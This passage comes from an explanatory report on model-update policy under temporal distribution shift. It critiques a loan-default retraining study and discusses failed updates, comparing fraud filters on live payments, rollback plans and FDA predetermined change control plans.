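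Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, weigh the cost of intervention against stability. They define volatility as the sum of the average absolute yearly changes in AUC and calibration error. They set the cost of retraining at 5 units and the cost of recalibration, which corrects the probabilities but not the ranking, at 1. They tested four policies on 1.35 million loans, training on loans from before 2010 and testing on each year from 2010 to 2018. One of the four, the selective policy, intervened only when the inputs had shifted a lot, or had shifted moderately and calibration was also poor.

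| Policy | AUC | Calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Selective updates | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

Rahman and Tabassum emphasise that the selective policy cut costs by about 73% compared with yearly retraining and was more stable. The saving is large under any reasonable accounting, although the reported cost of 12 units is higher than the 7 units that one retraining and two recalibrations should cost. The reported figure probably includes the initial training, which the paper did not count for the policy without updates.

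The claim about stability is weak. The 95% intervals for volatility overlap almost entirely, at 0.026 to 0.069 for selective updates and 0.028 to 0.066 for yearly retraining. Rahman and Tabassum also chose the policy's thresholds on the same years they used to score it, so a lender could not have known them in advance. Defaults can take years to appear, so a lender retraining in January 2015 would not have known how most of its 2014 loans would turn out.

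Low volatility, like low decay, is a poor goal by itself, because random guessing would achieve it. It is useful when each change creates a lot of work, for instance when a risk committee must approve new cut-offs every time the scores move. Other lenders would probably prefer the higher AUC if they had the resources to retrain.

### Updates that make things worse

A new version can be worse than the one it replaces. The study of adolescent suicide attempts found that a flexible refit could do worse if the new data contained too few events to support its extra parameters. In *When to Retrain*, a loan model that was already learning from each new label was slightly less accurate with full retraining on a small recent sample (70.2%) than without it (71.5%), because the retraining briefly discarded what the model had learned before.

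An update may also fix only the measure that triggered it. *Emerging algorithmic bias* describes three models for surgical patients from 2014 to 2023 and an automatic process that updated them when their calibration drifted. The process recalibrated the mortality model twice and the pneumonia model four times, which steadied their calibration but did not restore their accuracy. It recalibrated the readmission model six times, which restored both calibration and accuracy.

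*PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends finding the cause of a decline in performance before changing the model, then repeating every test the model passed before its first use. If a software update has added sales tax to payment amounts, the bank should fix the software, because a filter retrained on the faulty amounts will fail again when somebody corrects them.

The bank can compare a new filter with the old one by running both on live payments. They catch the same frauds wherever they agree, so staff need to check only the payments that one filter flags and the other passes. Suppose each filter flags 300 payments a day that the other passes. Staff check 100 from each group and find 20 frauds among those only the new filter flagged and 35 among those only the old one flagged. That works out to about 60 and 105 frauds per 300 payments, so the new filter is catching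 about 45 fewer frauds a day. A few days of checks would confirm this long before the disputes arrived.

If the new filter is worse, the bank can roll back to the old one. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that every update have a rollback plan, a record of versions and a named person who approves the change. The old filter will work only if the bank still produces the features it needs. It will also have the same weaknesses as before, which fraudsters may remember. A rollback therefore gives the bank time to find the fault in the new filter, but the bank still has the same reason to retrain.

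### Rules on updates

Some developers need a regulator's permission to change a model. The maker of a medical device may ordinarily have to submit a new application for a new version, which makes frequent retraining slow and expensive. The US Food and Drug Administration offers an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. According to *PRIME 2.0*, the developer describes in advance the changes it intends to make and how it will make them, including how it will retrain the model. If the plan is approved, the developer may not need to submit a new application for each of those changes.

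Such a plan suits routine retraining on recent cases better than responding to changes nobody foresaw. A hospital that starts using a new type of scanner may need a model with different inputs, and if the plan did not cover that change, the developer would presumably have to apply again. In the cost formula, the plan lowers $K$ for the updates it covers, which shortens the best interval between them. If approval of a single update costs four times as much as everything else in it, removing that cost reduces $K$ to a fifth of its value and shortens the best interval by slightly more than half.
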